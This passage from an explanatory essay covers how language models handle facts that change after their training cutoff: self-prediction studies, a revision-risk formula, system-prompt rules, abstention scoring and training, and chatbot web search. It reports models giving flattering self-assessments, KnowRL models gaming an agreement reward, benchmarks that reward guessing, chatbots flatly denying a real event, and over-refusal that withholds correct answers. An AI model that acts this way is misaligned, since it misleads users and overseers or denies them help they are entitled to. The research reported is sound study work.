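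Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reproduced these results with open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. They asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and measured how often the answers matched the training. The answers matched 100% of the time for risky choices and 82% for insecure code. For a game in which the model tries to make its partner say a secret word, they matched 68% to 72% of the time, depending on the word.

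Very little training was needed. Adding one fixed pattern to the model's activations produced nearly the same answers, and the patterns for risk and for insecure code were unrelated. Lindsey interprets a similar result as a sign of some introspection. A simpler possibility is that a general push towards risk makes a model both choose gambles and write "risk" when asked about itself.

That explanation works less well for an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, which Lindsey also describes. They trained GPT-4o to make choices using randomly generated weights for the features of each option. The model could then report those weights accurately without seeing its own choices. There is also evidence that self-descriptions can change with later training. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models trained into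 harmful behaviour described themselves as more harmful, and the descriptions shifted back after corrective training. The effect was weaker in models trained on code.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) presents the main challenge. It asked 12 model versions to predict their own behaviour in nine existing tests and compared the predictions with measured rates. One test measured, for each academic subject, how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The table gives the average correlation between each kind of prediction and the model's actual behaviour, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

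| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about AI assistants in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI assistants in general, after seeing them | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing them | 0.35 |
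| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI assistants in general, and worse than asking other models about themselves. The self-descriptions were also flattering, with models giving rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a typical AI agent. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 did not predict their own behaviour significantly better than the smaller models did.

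In one of the nine tests, models predicted their accuracy in different subjects. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was only 0.06 when the models worked from a description alone, and 0.43 after they saw the questions. Other models' predictions about themselves reached 0.62. A chatbot's general statement about which subjects it knows well therefore deserves little weight.

These results don't necessarily contradict Betley and colleagues' findings. Their models had just learned one strong tendency and only had to name its direction. Blandfort and Pawar gave ordinary models the harder task of predicting which situations would bring out a behaviour more often. They also trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved some narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the models partly described how they had behaved before the training.

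A lean towards growth advice, acquired gradually throughout training, seems closer to the tendencies that Blandfort and Pawar measured. In an everyday example, the coding models that Twist and colleagues tested usually recommended one programming language for a project and then used another. If a chatbot tells the baker that it favours growth, it may only be repeating what people write about chatbots. The baker would learn more by also describing a bakery that ought to stay small and seeing whether the advice changes.

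## Warnings based on elapsed time and standing instructions

A chatbot whose training text ends in June has no record of a change that a medical society made to its guideline in August, and the old advice will still look familiar to it. But its training text can include the fact that societies revise such guidelines every few years. If someone also supplies its cutoff and today's date, the chatbot has enough information to estimate how likely the advice is to be out of date.

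### Estimating the risk

Let r be the average number of revisions a year and g the gap in years between the cutoff and today. Divide the gap into n short intervals, each with a chance of rg/n of containing a revision. The chance that none of them contains one is (1 − rg/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−rg) as the intervals get shorter. The risk of at least one revision is therefore:

risk = 1 − exp(−r × g)

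Suppose the society changes a recommendation once every five years on average, so r is 0.2, and a patient asks about it 18 months after the cutoff. Then r × g is 0.3, and the risk is 1 − 0.74, or about 26%. If the chatbot's answer relies on ten such recommendations that change independently, the chance that at least one has changed is 1 − 0.74¹⁰, or about 95%.

| Revisions a year | After 6 months | After 18 months | After 3 years |
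|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 26% | 45% |
| 1 | 39% | 78% | 95% |

The formula assumes that a revision is equally likely at any time, but many organisations follow a schedule. If the society revised its advice exactly every five years, a recommendation that was four years old at the cutoff would certainly change within 18 months, while a brand-new one would not change in that time. The figure for ten recommendations also assumes that they change independently. If they all come from one document that the society replaces as a whole, the chance that any has changed could be as low as 26%.

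The rate should count only revisions that change the advice. Bergamaschi and colleagues compared two editions of BMJ Best Practice and found substantively different clinical advice in only about half of the revised topics. A rate based on publication dates alone could therefore be about twice as high as it should be.

The formula probably underestimates the risk more often than it overestimates it. It assumes the model gives the advice that was current at its cutoff. If the model's effective cutoff for the subject is a year earlier, the gap is 2.5 years and the risk is 39%. The model may also repeat an older version of the advice even though it has learned the newer one, and the formula doesn't account for that.

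Elbadry and colleagues compared this formula with their probe for outdated names. They set r to the rate at which each post or company had changed hands before the model's cutoff. On the 92% of questions where the post or company had changed hands at least once before the cutoff, the formula had an AUROC of 0.709 and the probe had one of 0.905. The formula still did better than every measure of the model's confidence or correctness, the best of which averaged 0.56.

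On the remaining 8% of questions, the formula scored 0.5, which is chance. A post that has never changed hands has a recorded rate of zero, so its estimated risk stays at zero however much time passes. Using the average rate for similar posts would be an obvious improvement, since even a club that has never replaced its coach will eventually do so.

### Whether models can judge how fast facts change

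A chatbot usually has no table of past revisions, so it has to judge for itself how quickly a fact changes. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) tested the simpler task of deciding whether the answer to a question will change at all. Most of their questions came from real users of an AI assistant, and linguists labelled each one as stable or changeable. After seeing ten examples, twelve models classified 1,270 test questions in seven languages.

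Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B did best, with average F1 scores of about 0.87 out of 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.81. Guessing would have scored 0.64, and two versions of Phi-3 did worse than that. A small classifier the team trained for this task scored 0.91, so a developer could run one alongside the chatbot instead of relying on the chatbot's own judgement.

The models' uncertainty about their answers was a much weaker guide to the linguists' labels, with correlations of 0.17 to 0.35. Asking a model directly seems to work better for this purpose than looking at its probabilities.

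But a yes-or-no label doesn't show how quickly a fact changes. The world's tallest building and the price of bread both change, but a warning about the price of bread is far more urgent. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, came closer to the rate the formula requires by predicting how long a fact will stay true. Discarding facts that were likely to change quickly improved calibration on questions about a later period. Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024), in *MuLan*, found that six models' confidence and internal representations differed between changeable and fixed facts, which suggests that models learn some of this distinction from ordinary training.

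Dates in the training text probably help. Elbadry and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.945 for the quarter of facts with the most dated mentions in a public training corpus, and 0.782 for the quarter with the fewest. An earlier paper, *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021), found that training models on text together with its date improved their calibration when they predicted facts from later periods.

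It is less clear whether models can estimate how quickly medical advice changes. Elbadry and colleagues leave guidelines, legislation and software to future work. In tests by Guan and colleagues, GPT-5's answers about when recommendations had changed usually followed no coherent pattern. A model that can't date past revisions may be poor at predicting the next one.

Even a good judgement about whether an answer will change can be hard to validate, because the tests go out of date too. Pletenev and colleagues used their classifier to help predict whether Llama 3.1 8B would answer questions correctly, but the gains were small and inconsistent across six standard datasets. One of those datasets still gives Beijing as the reference answer for the host of the next Winter Olympics, so a model that gave this outdated answer would be marked correct.

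### Cutoff instructions in Claude's system prompts

Anthropic's system prompts supply two of the three numbers in the formula, the cutoff and today's date. In the prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 from April 2026, Anthropic gives the end of January 2026 as the model's reliable cutoff, and software fills in the date of the conversation. The model's instructions are to:

- answer as a well-informed person in January 2026 would when speaking to someone today
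- explain that it often can't know about events after the cutoff
- give its latest information about matters such as who holds an office, while warning that this may be outdated and pointing to web search
- neither agree with nor deny claims about later events while search is off
- mention the cutoff only when it is relevant

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian page that gives the prompt in English, has a version from 9 November. That version keeps all these rules in fewer words and moves the cutoff to the end of May.

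The rule about a well-informed person could produce specific warnings. A cardiologist in May would know which guidelines were about to change, and could tell someone in November to look for the new editions. But Anthropic gives the model no rates of change and no threshold for a warning. According to the prompt, "Wherever its knowledge could be superseded, Claude says so". In November, five months after the cutoff, the formula gives an 8% risk that a recommendation that changes every five years on average is out of date. A strict reading would require a warning there and on most other medical answers, while the rule about relevance would favor fewer warnings.

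The prompt's example of changeable information is current officeholders. It is fairly obvious that an answer about them may be out of date, but this is much less obvious for a question like the one Pęzik and colleagues asked about lead in workers' blood. A model following the prompt could easily leave out the warning in such a case.

The rule against denying later events should at least prevent arguments like the one Karpathy had with Gemini 3. If the patient mentions the August guideline, Claude should say it can't check the claim without search. That leaves the patient without an answer, but it is better than insisting the old drug is still the first choice.

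These instructions don't show how often Claude follows them. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that small models could repeat a date from the system prompt while their verb tenses still implied another year. Anthropic also publishes only one version of the instructions for each current model. It uses that version in some chats with search turned off, and doesn't publish the versions for chats with search on.

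### OpenAI's rules on uncertainty

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out the behaviour that OpenAI trains its models towards. It covers the API as well as ChatGPT, whereas Anthropic's updates to its prompts reach only its own apps. The October 2025 version lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the harm from mistakes such as a wrong medication dose. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

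OpenAI's Model Spec gives each rule a level of authority. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, the lowest level that still has any authority. A user can override a guideline without meaning to. OpenAI's example is a request to talk like a realistic pirate, which cancels the guideline against swearing. By the same logic, a patient who asks for a one-word answer might not be warned that the answer could be out of date.

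OpenAI has since changed both the rules and the models. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 revision of the document added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". In March 2026, an update to GPT-5.3 Instant had reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" in response to users' feedback. Anthropic similarly asks for brief caveats in its prompts for Opus 4.7 and Opus 5. Warnings about outdated advice therefore conflict with a general effort to make chatbots hedge less.

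### Correcting single facts by hand

Developers can also put a correction in the system prompt. In its prompt for Opus 4.7, Anthropic tells the model to direct people with eating disorders to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline instead of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) helpline, which is permanently disconnected. It is sensible to correct this fact by hand because someone in distress who called the old number would get no help.

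The Opus 5 prompt still contains the correction, although that model's training text runs to the end of May 2026 and Anthropic was already using it in February. Anthropic may have copied it from older prompts, or it may still be necessary, because years of pages listing the old helpline could easily outnumber the pages about its closure.

Another hand-written notice covers an event after the Opus 5 cutoff. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two of its models because of American export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. Willison (2026) quotes the notice on his blog and explains that it prevents Claude from giving incorrect answers about these events. The notice partly allows for becoming outdated itself by warning that things may have changed since.

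Each such line needs to be kept up to date. When Claude Fable 5.2 replaced Fable 5.1, Anthropic had to change the list of current models in the Opus 5 prompt. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) shows that the older model's prompt also had the new list by 9 November.

This approach can't cover medicine. Bergamaschi and colleagues counted 140 topics in BMJ Best Practice whose American advice changed substantively in nine months. At 28 words each, the length of the helpline correction, corrections for those topics would add about 3,900 words to every conversation, including the baker's. They would cover only one reference work and one country, and someone would first have to notice every change.

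A rule about a whole class of facts scales better. In the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic tells the model to look up the product label when someone asks about a child's dose of an over-the-counter medicine. If the model can't find the label, it must not give a dose from memory and should refer the parent to the label, a pharmacist or a doctor. This rule covers every such product and any future label change. The drawback is that a parent without web search gets no dose, even when the model could have given the right one from memory.

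### The cost of too many warnings

A warning on every answer is easy to write and rarely useful. Consider 1,000 answers given 18 months after a model's cutoff, with invented numbers:

| Kind of fact | Answers | Revisions a year | Expected to be outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and settled science | 700 | 0.002 | 2 |
| Treatment recommendations | 200 | 0.2 | 52 |
| Officeholders and software versions | 100 | 1 | 78 |

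If the chatbot adds a warning to all 1,000 answers, about 13% of the warnings will be on outdated answers. If it warns only about the last two kinds of fact, that share rises to 43%, and it misses only two outdated answers. This requires the chatbot to sort the questions correctly, but not to detect any revisions.

Too much doubt can also leave the user with fewer correct answers. In the guideline test by Guan and colleagues, GPT-4o chose "I do not know" for more than a third of the questions, while GPT-4.1 never did. GPT-4o's share of outdated answers was 9 percentage points lower than GPT-4.1's, but its share of correct answers was also 26 points lower.

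The doubt wasn't well targeted either. Among valid answers that gave a definite recommendation, 14% of GPT-4o's and 19% of GPT-4.1's were outdated. The models may differ both in what they learned and in how readily they decline, so this comparison is only a rough measure of the downside of caution. A model that is wrong about its cutoff could do worse, and van Adrichem and colleagues mention excessive refusals as one possible result.

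### How people respond to caveats

A warning only helps if it changes what people do. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that people relied heavily on models' answers whether or not the wording expressed certainty. A plain statement that the old drug is the first choice may therefore persuade a patient as well as an emphatic one, so leaving out the warning can mislead them. The study provides weaker evidence on whether an explicit warning would make the patient check the advice.

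Asking models to state their confidence was not a good solution. Zhou and colleagues found that models tended to be overconfident, and on average 47% of their confident answers were wrong. People who rated answers for post-training also preferred text without expressions of uncertainty, which may teach models to leave them out.

The content of the warning probably matters too. A generic warning might read, "My information may be out of date, so please ask a doctor." A specific one might read, "This is from the society's 2021 guideline. The society revises it about every five years, so check whether a new edition has changed the first-choice drug." The chatbot could write the specific warning without knowing about the August revision. That warning gives the patient one document to look for and a reason to expect a change, though it is unclear how many more patients would look.

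In a specific caveat, the model might give the wrong year or name a guideline that doesn't exist. A caveat about one item can also make the rest of the answer seem current. If an answer contains ten recommendations like those in the first example and the caveat names one, the chance that at least one of the other nine has changed is still 93%.

The baker needs a different kind of caveat, because nobody issues revised editions of the advice to expand and the formula has no rate to use. A useful caveat would state the assumption, for example that the baker wants a bigger business. OpenAI's guidelines, as thezvi lists them, include stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions when appropriate. According to Anthropic's Opus 4.7 prompt, people who leave out minor details usually want an answer "now, not to be interviewed first". Whether the baker wants to grow is not a minor detail, but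 a chatbot can write a fluent expansion plan without asking.

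## Training and scoring models to say they do not know

A model told to admit uncertainty still has the habits it learned in training, and most tests of AI models reward guessing. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, guessing can only raise the score. Penalties for wrong answers remove that incentive, and training with them can make a model invent fewer answers. But if the answer key is as old as the training text, an outdated drug recommendation will count as correct, and training will reward the model for giving it.

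### Why guessing pays

Suppose a test question is about the birthday of someone the model knows nothing about. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" always earns zero. Guessing therefore gives a higher expected score, even though the guess is almost certainly wrong.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a major reason models keep inventing answers is that developers tune and choose them by their scores on tests that give no credit for "I don't know". They checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no such credit. The tenth, WildBench, grades answers on a scale, but its rubric may still rate an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains some invented details.

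Scoring by accuracy alone can rank a model above one that makes far fewer errors. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version published in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini answers nearly all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer, but o4-mini would rank higher on a leaderboard because its accuracy is slightly higher.

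The same paper tested a simple way to reduce errors. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they agreed and declined to answer otherwise. The table shows the results as percentages calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct with check | Wrong with check | Declined with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
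| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

For GPT-5, the check removed 30 wrong answers per 100 questions, along with 7 correct ones. Most people asking about a drug would accept that trade, but an accuracy score reflects only the 7 lost answers. These models are about a year old, and the check is not a training method. Still, the result gives a rough idea of how often caution withholds a correct answer, which for GPT-5 was about one in five of the newly withheld answers.

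### Setting a penalty

The 2025 paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and stating the scoring rule in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering has a higher expected score than declining when p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The penalty therefore makes answering worthwhile only when the probability of being correct, p, is above the stated threshold, t.

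With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) A model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 if it answers, so it should decline. The next table gives the expected score for other cases.

| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
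| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Stating the scoring rule in the prompt helps some models even without the consistency check. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4's average score was 0.02 without it and 0.22 with it. GPT-5 went from 0.05 to 0.18, and Gemini 3 Pro only from 0.43 to 0.46. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question.

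The proposal is easier to apply to tests than to conversations. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely give a confidence threshold, and patients don't say how heavily to weigh a mistake against a correct answer. A developer has to choose the threshold for them, and one suited to questions about drug doses would be far too strict for trivia questions.

### How current models score

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* benchmark penalises errors. Its questions cover business, health, law, science, software and the humanities, and its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Each wrong answer therefore carries a penalty of 1, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 50%.

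In the newest results, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67. It answered 79% of the questions correctly, so it must have got about 12% wrong and declined or partly answered the other 9%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is far more cautious. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate of any model with at least 45% accuracy. The benchmark defines this rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Three settings of Fable 5.2 have the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so Carbon's net score can't be higher than that and its accuracy can't be much above 65%.

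The table shows these results, in percent, alongside those of Fable 5.1 on the benchmark's older question set. The ranges for Carbon follow from the limits on its accuracy.

| Model | Questions | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 45 to 65 | 1 to 2 | 33 to 53 | 43 to 64 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | older set | 67 | 24 | 9 | 43 |

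Fable 5.2 has the higher net score because it knows more. Its hallucination rate is about 57%, meaning that it gave a wrong answer to 12 of the 21 questions it didn't know. If each mistake lost 9 points, its score would fall to about −29, while Carbon's would be between 24 and 52. This comparison isn't fair, because a model told about the larger penalty might decline more often. But someone who can't check the answers might be better off with Carbon, despite its lower net score under the original scoring.

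Fable 5.2 made half as many errors as Fable 5.1, even though Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy. The share of questions it declined or partly answered stayed at about 9%, so most of the improvement seems to come from greater knowledge, with only a modest change in how it handles what it doesn't know.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, had a hallucination rate of 51% on the older questions, against 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Accuracy rose by 4 points at the same time, so the drop didn't come from refusing questions the model could answer. These figures change quickly, since the leading models scored only slightly above zero when the benchmark came out (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

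The hallucination rate is a poor measure by itself, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declined most of the questions, had the lowest rate in an earlier Artificial Analysis ranking, at 1%. None of these scores separates facts a model never learned from facts that changed after its training, so they can't show whether Fable 5.2 or Carbon would be the better choice for the patient.

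### Teaching a model from its own errors

A developer can use the same idea in training. The simplest method turns a model's mistakes into examples of declining:

1. Collect questions with known answers, and have the model answer each one several times.
2. Compare its answers with the key.
3. Where the model is usually right, keep the correct answer as the training example. Where it is usually wrong, replace the answer with "I don't know".
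4. Train the model on these examples with supervised fine-tuning.

The model should then learn to decline similar questions, including ones outside the training set, as long as its computation distinguishes what it knows from what it doesn't. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that similar supervised training could help models decline more of the questions they should, when applied carefully. But the model may also learn to decline questions it could have answered. Step 3 causes some of this, because a model that gets a question right four times out of ten still knows something about it.

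Reinforcement learning lets the model learn by trial and error when to answer and when to decline. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a common scheme that gives a positive reward for a correct answer, nothing for declining, and a fixed penalty λ for an error. If a correct answer earns 1, answering has a higher expected reward than declining when the model's chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). The TruthRL method uses a penalty of 1, so its threshold is 50%.

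TruthRL trains with GRPO, in which a model writes several answers and the better-rewarded ones become more likely. Suppose a model answers a question eight times, with three correct answers, four wrong ones and one "I don't know". The average reward is (3 − 4 + 0)/8, or −0.125. Declining earns 0, which is above average, so training makes it more likely, though it favours the correct answers even more. If five answers were correct and two wrong, the average would be 0.375, and training would make declining less likely.

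This can go wrong if the model declines too often. When all eight attempts are "I don't know", they all earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) addresses this kind of collapse and proposes a fix.

The size of the reward for declining to answer also matters. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* found that a moderate reward could cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Some of its experiments used mathematics problems, where success seems to depend mostly on how hard the problem is, so the results may not apply to gaps in factual knowledge.

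Newer methods try to reduce needless refusals. *CalibraRL* (2026) trains models that answer from supplied documents, and its objective discourages unnecessary refusals as well as wrong answers. It measures the model's confidence by the average probability of the tokens in an answer. Another approach is to make the confidence threshold for answering adjustable, so that a developer could require more certainty about a child's medicine than about a film's release date. An earlier method, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for each wrong-answer penalty, while *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* aims for finer control over the threshold and reports that its method largely preserves general abilities.

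### Rewarding agreement instead of correctness

Answer keys are expensive, so Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, tried to do without one. They trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to judge more consistently which tasks they can do. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The model receives a few examples of answerable and unanswerable questions, and writes about 50 to 60 new tasks that it classes as feasible or infeasible for itself.
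2. It then judges each task eight separate times.
3. The reward is the share of the eight judgements that agree with the majority. If six say "infeasible" and two say "feasible", the reward is 0.75.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to raise this reward, and the next round begins.

The models soon took a shortcut by producing tasks that were much too simple or too complex, and by using certain keywords or phrases that made agreement more likely. Kale and Dhami therefore filtered out tasks that resembled earlier ones, were badly written, or mentioned things like images and video, which a text-only model can easily recognise as beyond its abilities.

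One test measured whether a model's later judgements of the tasks it had written matched its own earlier classification of them. The other used 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions from SelfAware, an existing dataset.

| Model | Consistency before | Consistency after 30 rounds | SelfAware F1 before | SelfAware F1 after 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.6 | 43.0 | 56.1 | 63.1 |
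| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2 | 48.3 | 62.2 | 68.3 |

Kale and Dhami report gains of up to 28% in consistency and 12% in F1. These percentages are relative to the starting scores; in absolute terms, consistency rose by about 9 points and F1 by 6 or 7. Progress had nearly stopped by the end.

The F1 gains don't show whether the models missed fewer unanswerable questions or wrongly rejected fewer answerable ones. If the score treats "unanswerable" as the label to find, a model that rejected all 1,000 questions would get an F1 of 66.7, higher than Llama's final result and close to Qwen's. A developer would need to see the two error rates separately before using the method in a chatbot.

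Rewarding agreement also has a more basic problem, which is that the model gets the full reward even if all eight judgements are wrong in the same way. The model would probably class a question about the first-choice drug for a common condition as feasible all eight times, because it is an ordinary, answerable question. KnowRL would then strengthen the model's confidence, regardless of what the medical society had decided in August.

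### When the answer key is out of date

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, points out that a model can avoid inventing answers by declining to answer when it is uncertain. Declining works when the model lacks knowledge. The theory in the *Nature* paper predicts, for example, that if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, a pre-trained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. But the old drug appears on thousands of pages, so neither this theory nor the model's own uncertainty gives any warning about it.

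An outdated answer key can make the problem worse by rewarding outdated advice. If a grader wrote the key in June, a model earns a full point for naming the old drug with complete confidence and nothing for declining because the guideline was due for revision. If the key is older than the training text, a model that has learned the new drug loses points for recommending it.

An example shows how quickly a well-trained model can start giving bad advice. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right about the recommendation in force at its cutoff, and has learned to answer only when it is more than 75% confident. The society changes the recommendation once every five years on average, as in the earlier formula for elapsed time. Each wrong answer loses 3 points.

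| Time since cutoff | Chance of being right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.60 |
| 6 months | 81% | 0.26 |
| 11 months | 75% | 0.00 |
| 18 months | 67% | −0.33 |
| 3 years | 49% | −1.02 |

After about 11 months, the model should stop giving the recommendation as settled advice. But if every question in its training was scored against an answer key from the time of its cutoff, it was never penalized because a fact had changed, and it will still answer as if it had a 90% chance of being right. More training on the same key won't fix this overconfidence, because the model is already well calibrated on the facts as they stood at the cutoff.

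To teach a model which kinds of fact tend to change, a developer would need questions with answers from well after its cutoff. For example, the developer could take a model whose training text ends in June 2024 and ask it questions with a date of June 2025 or June 2026 in the prompt. The answer key would give the answers that were correct on that date, and the questions would cover both facts that had changed and facts that had not. The developer would then have to test the model on facts left out of this training, because it might just have memorised the new answers.

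Suitable questions already exist in medicine. Vladika and colleagues collected changed Cochrane verdicts, and Guan and colleagues collected changed guideline recommendations. A developer could train an older model using the changes that came after its cutoff, then check whether what the model learned carries over to a newer one.

However, this training could lead to many needless refusals. Cochrane changed its verdict on about a third of the topics it had reviewed more than once. If a model knew every old verdict but couldn't tell which ones were likely to change, each would have a 67% chance of being right, and with a confidence threshold of 75% the model would learn to decline them all. It would withhold two good answers for every outdated one. The training would be useful only if the model could learn which verdicts are more likely to change, such as those on treatments with large trials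 under way.

The model could reduce this drawback with a third option between answering and declining, which is to name the drug and add the kind of specific warning described earlier. Such an answer doesn't fit naturally into a scoring rule that allows only correct, wrong and "I don't know". A developer could give it, say, half a point if the recommendation had changed and nearly a full point if it hadn't, with no extra credit for warnings about facts that don't change, such as the boiling point of water.

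Researchers have already tried parts of this. Dhingra and colleagues trained models on text labeled with dates, and Zhang and Choi developed a method of discarding changeable facts. Both approaches improved calibration. Elbadry and colleagues used later answers to train a probe to detect changed facts. These results suggest that a model could learn something from later answer keys, but they don't show whether a chatbot rewarded in this way would give better advice, because Elbadry's probe only reads a model's activations and the other two methods don't reward a model for declining to answer.

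The baker's question has no answer key, old or current. If people who share the usual enthusiasm for growth wrote one, training would reward the common view, and a reward for agreement like KnowRL's could strengthen it further. Experienced advisers could write a better key for the paired bakeries described earlier. Kalai and colleagues count asking for more context as a way of abstaining, which suits this case. If a model estimates a 70% chance that the baker wants to grow and the threshold for answering is 75%, asking scores highest.

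## Web search and new evidence

A chatbot with web search can read the new August guideline on the medical society's website even if it didn't learn it in training. To give the patient the right advice, it has to run a search, find the new guideline, use it over what it learned in training, and revise its advice to match. If each step independently worked 90% of the time, all four would work only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

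### Deciding to search

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it, and ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Wired called this expected behaviour, because the training data for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024.

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). It asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search. Searching costs money and slows answers, so companies use automated systems to decide which questions need it, and they don't disclose how those systems work.

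Both explanations are partly right. Because of the cutoff, the model had no training data about the raid, and without a search it could not retrieve any news of it. A search in the first few hours would also have found less coverage than one on 5 January. Neither explanation accounts for the flat denial, since data that ended more than a year earlier gave no grounds for one. Perplexity, which advertises real-time search, went further and suggested that claims of a capture probably came from misinformation. A spokesperson told Wired that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which CJR takes to mean that the question received fewer computing resources.

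Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, measured more systematically when chatbots decide to search. They wrote 200 general-knowledge questions and 200 about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' training data ended. One news question was which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi on a given day. They recorded when five commercial products searched, but problems with the test software made the results for two of them unreliable. The table shows how often the other three searched. In the table, a time cue is a year or a word such as "recent" in the question.

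| Product | General knowledge | News, with a time cue | News, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1% | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 0% | 34% | 2% |

Mistral Small was right 38 of the 39 times it searched. On the 152 news questions where it didn't search, it chose "not enough information" 90 times, even though it could have looked up the answer. This may be partly because the researchers told Mistral Small and Grok to search only for current information or obscure facts. A software error kept GPT-5 mini from receiving this instruction.

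The patient's question about the first-choice drug has no time cue and looks like general knowledge, which these products almost never searched for. They rarely needed to in the test, because they could answer nearly all the general questions from memory. But the test had no questions about familiar facts that had recently changed, so the products might search for the patient's guideline much less often than they did for news questions without a time cue (77% to 82% of the time). Adding the year to the question or asking the chatbot to search would probably help.

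Newer models differ widely. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 1,000 messages from real users. They then turned search off and resent each model the messages for which it had searched. AI judges scored the factual accuracy of both sets of answers out of 5.

| Model | Messages it searched for | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
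|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 14% | 2.81 | 3.50 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 58% | 2.50 | 3.13 |
| Grok-4.3 | 77% | 3.30 | 3.81 |
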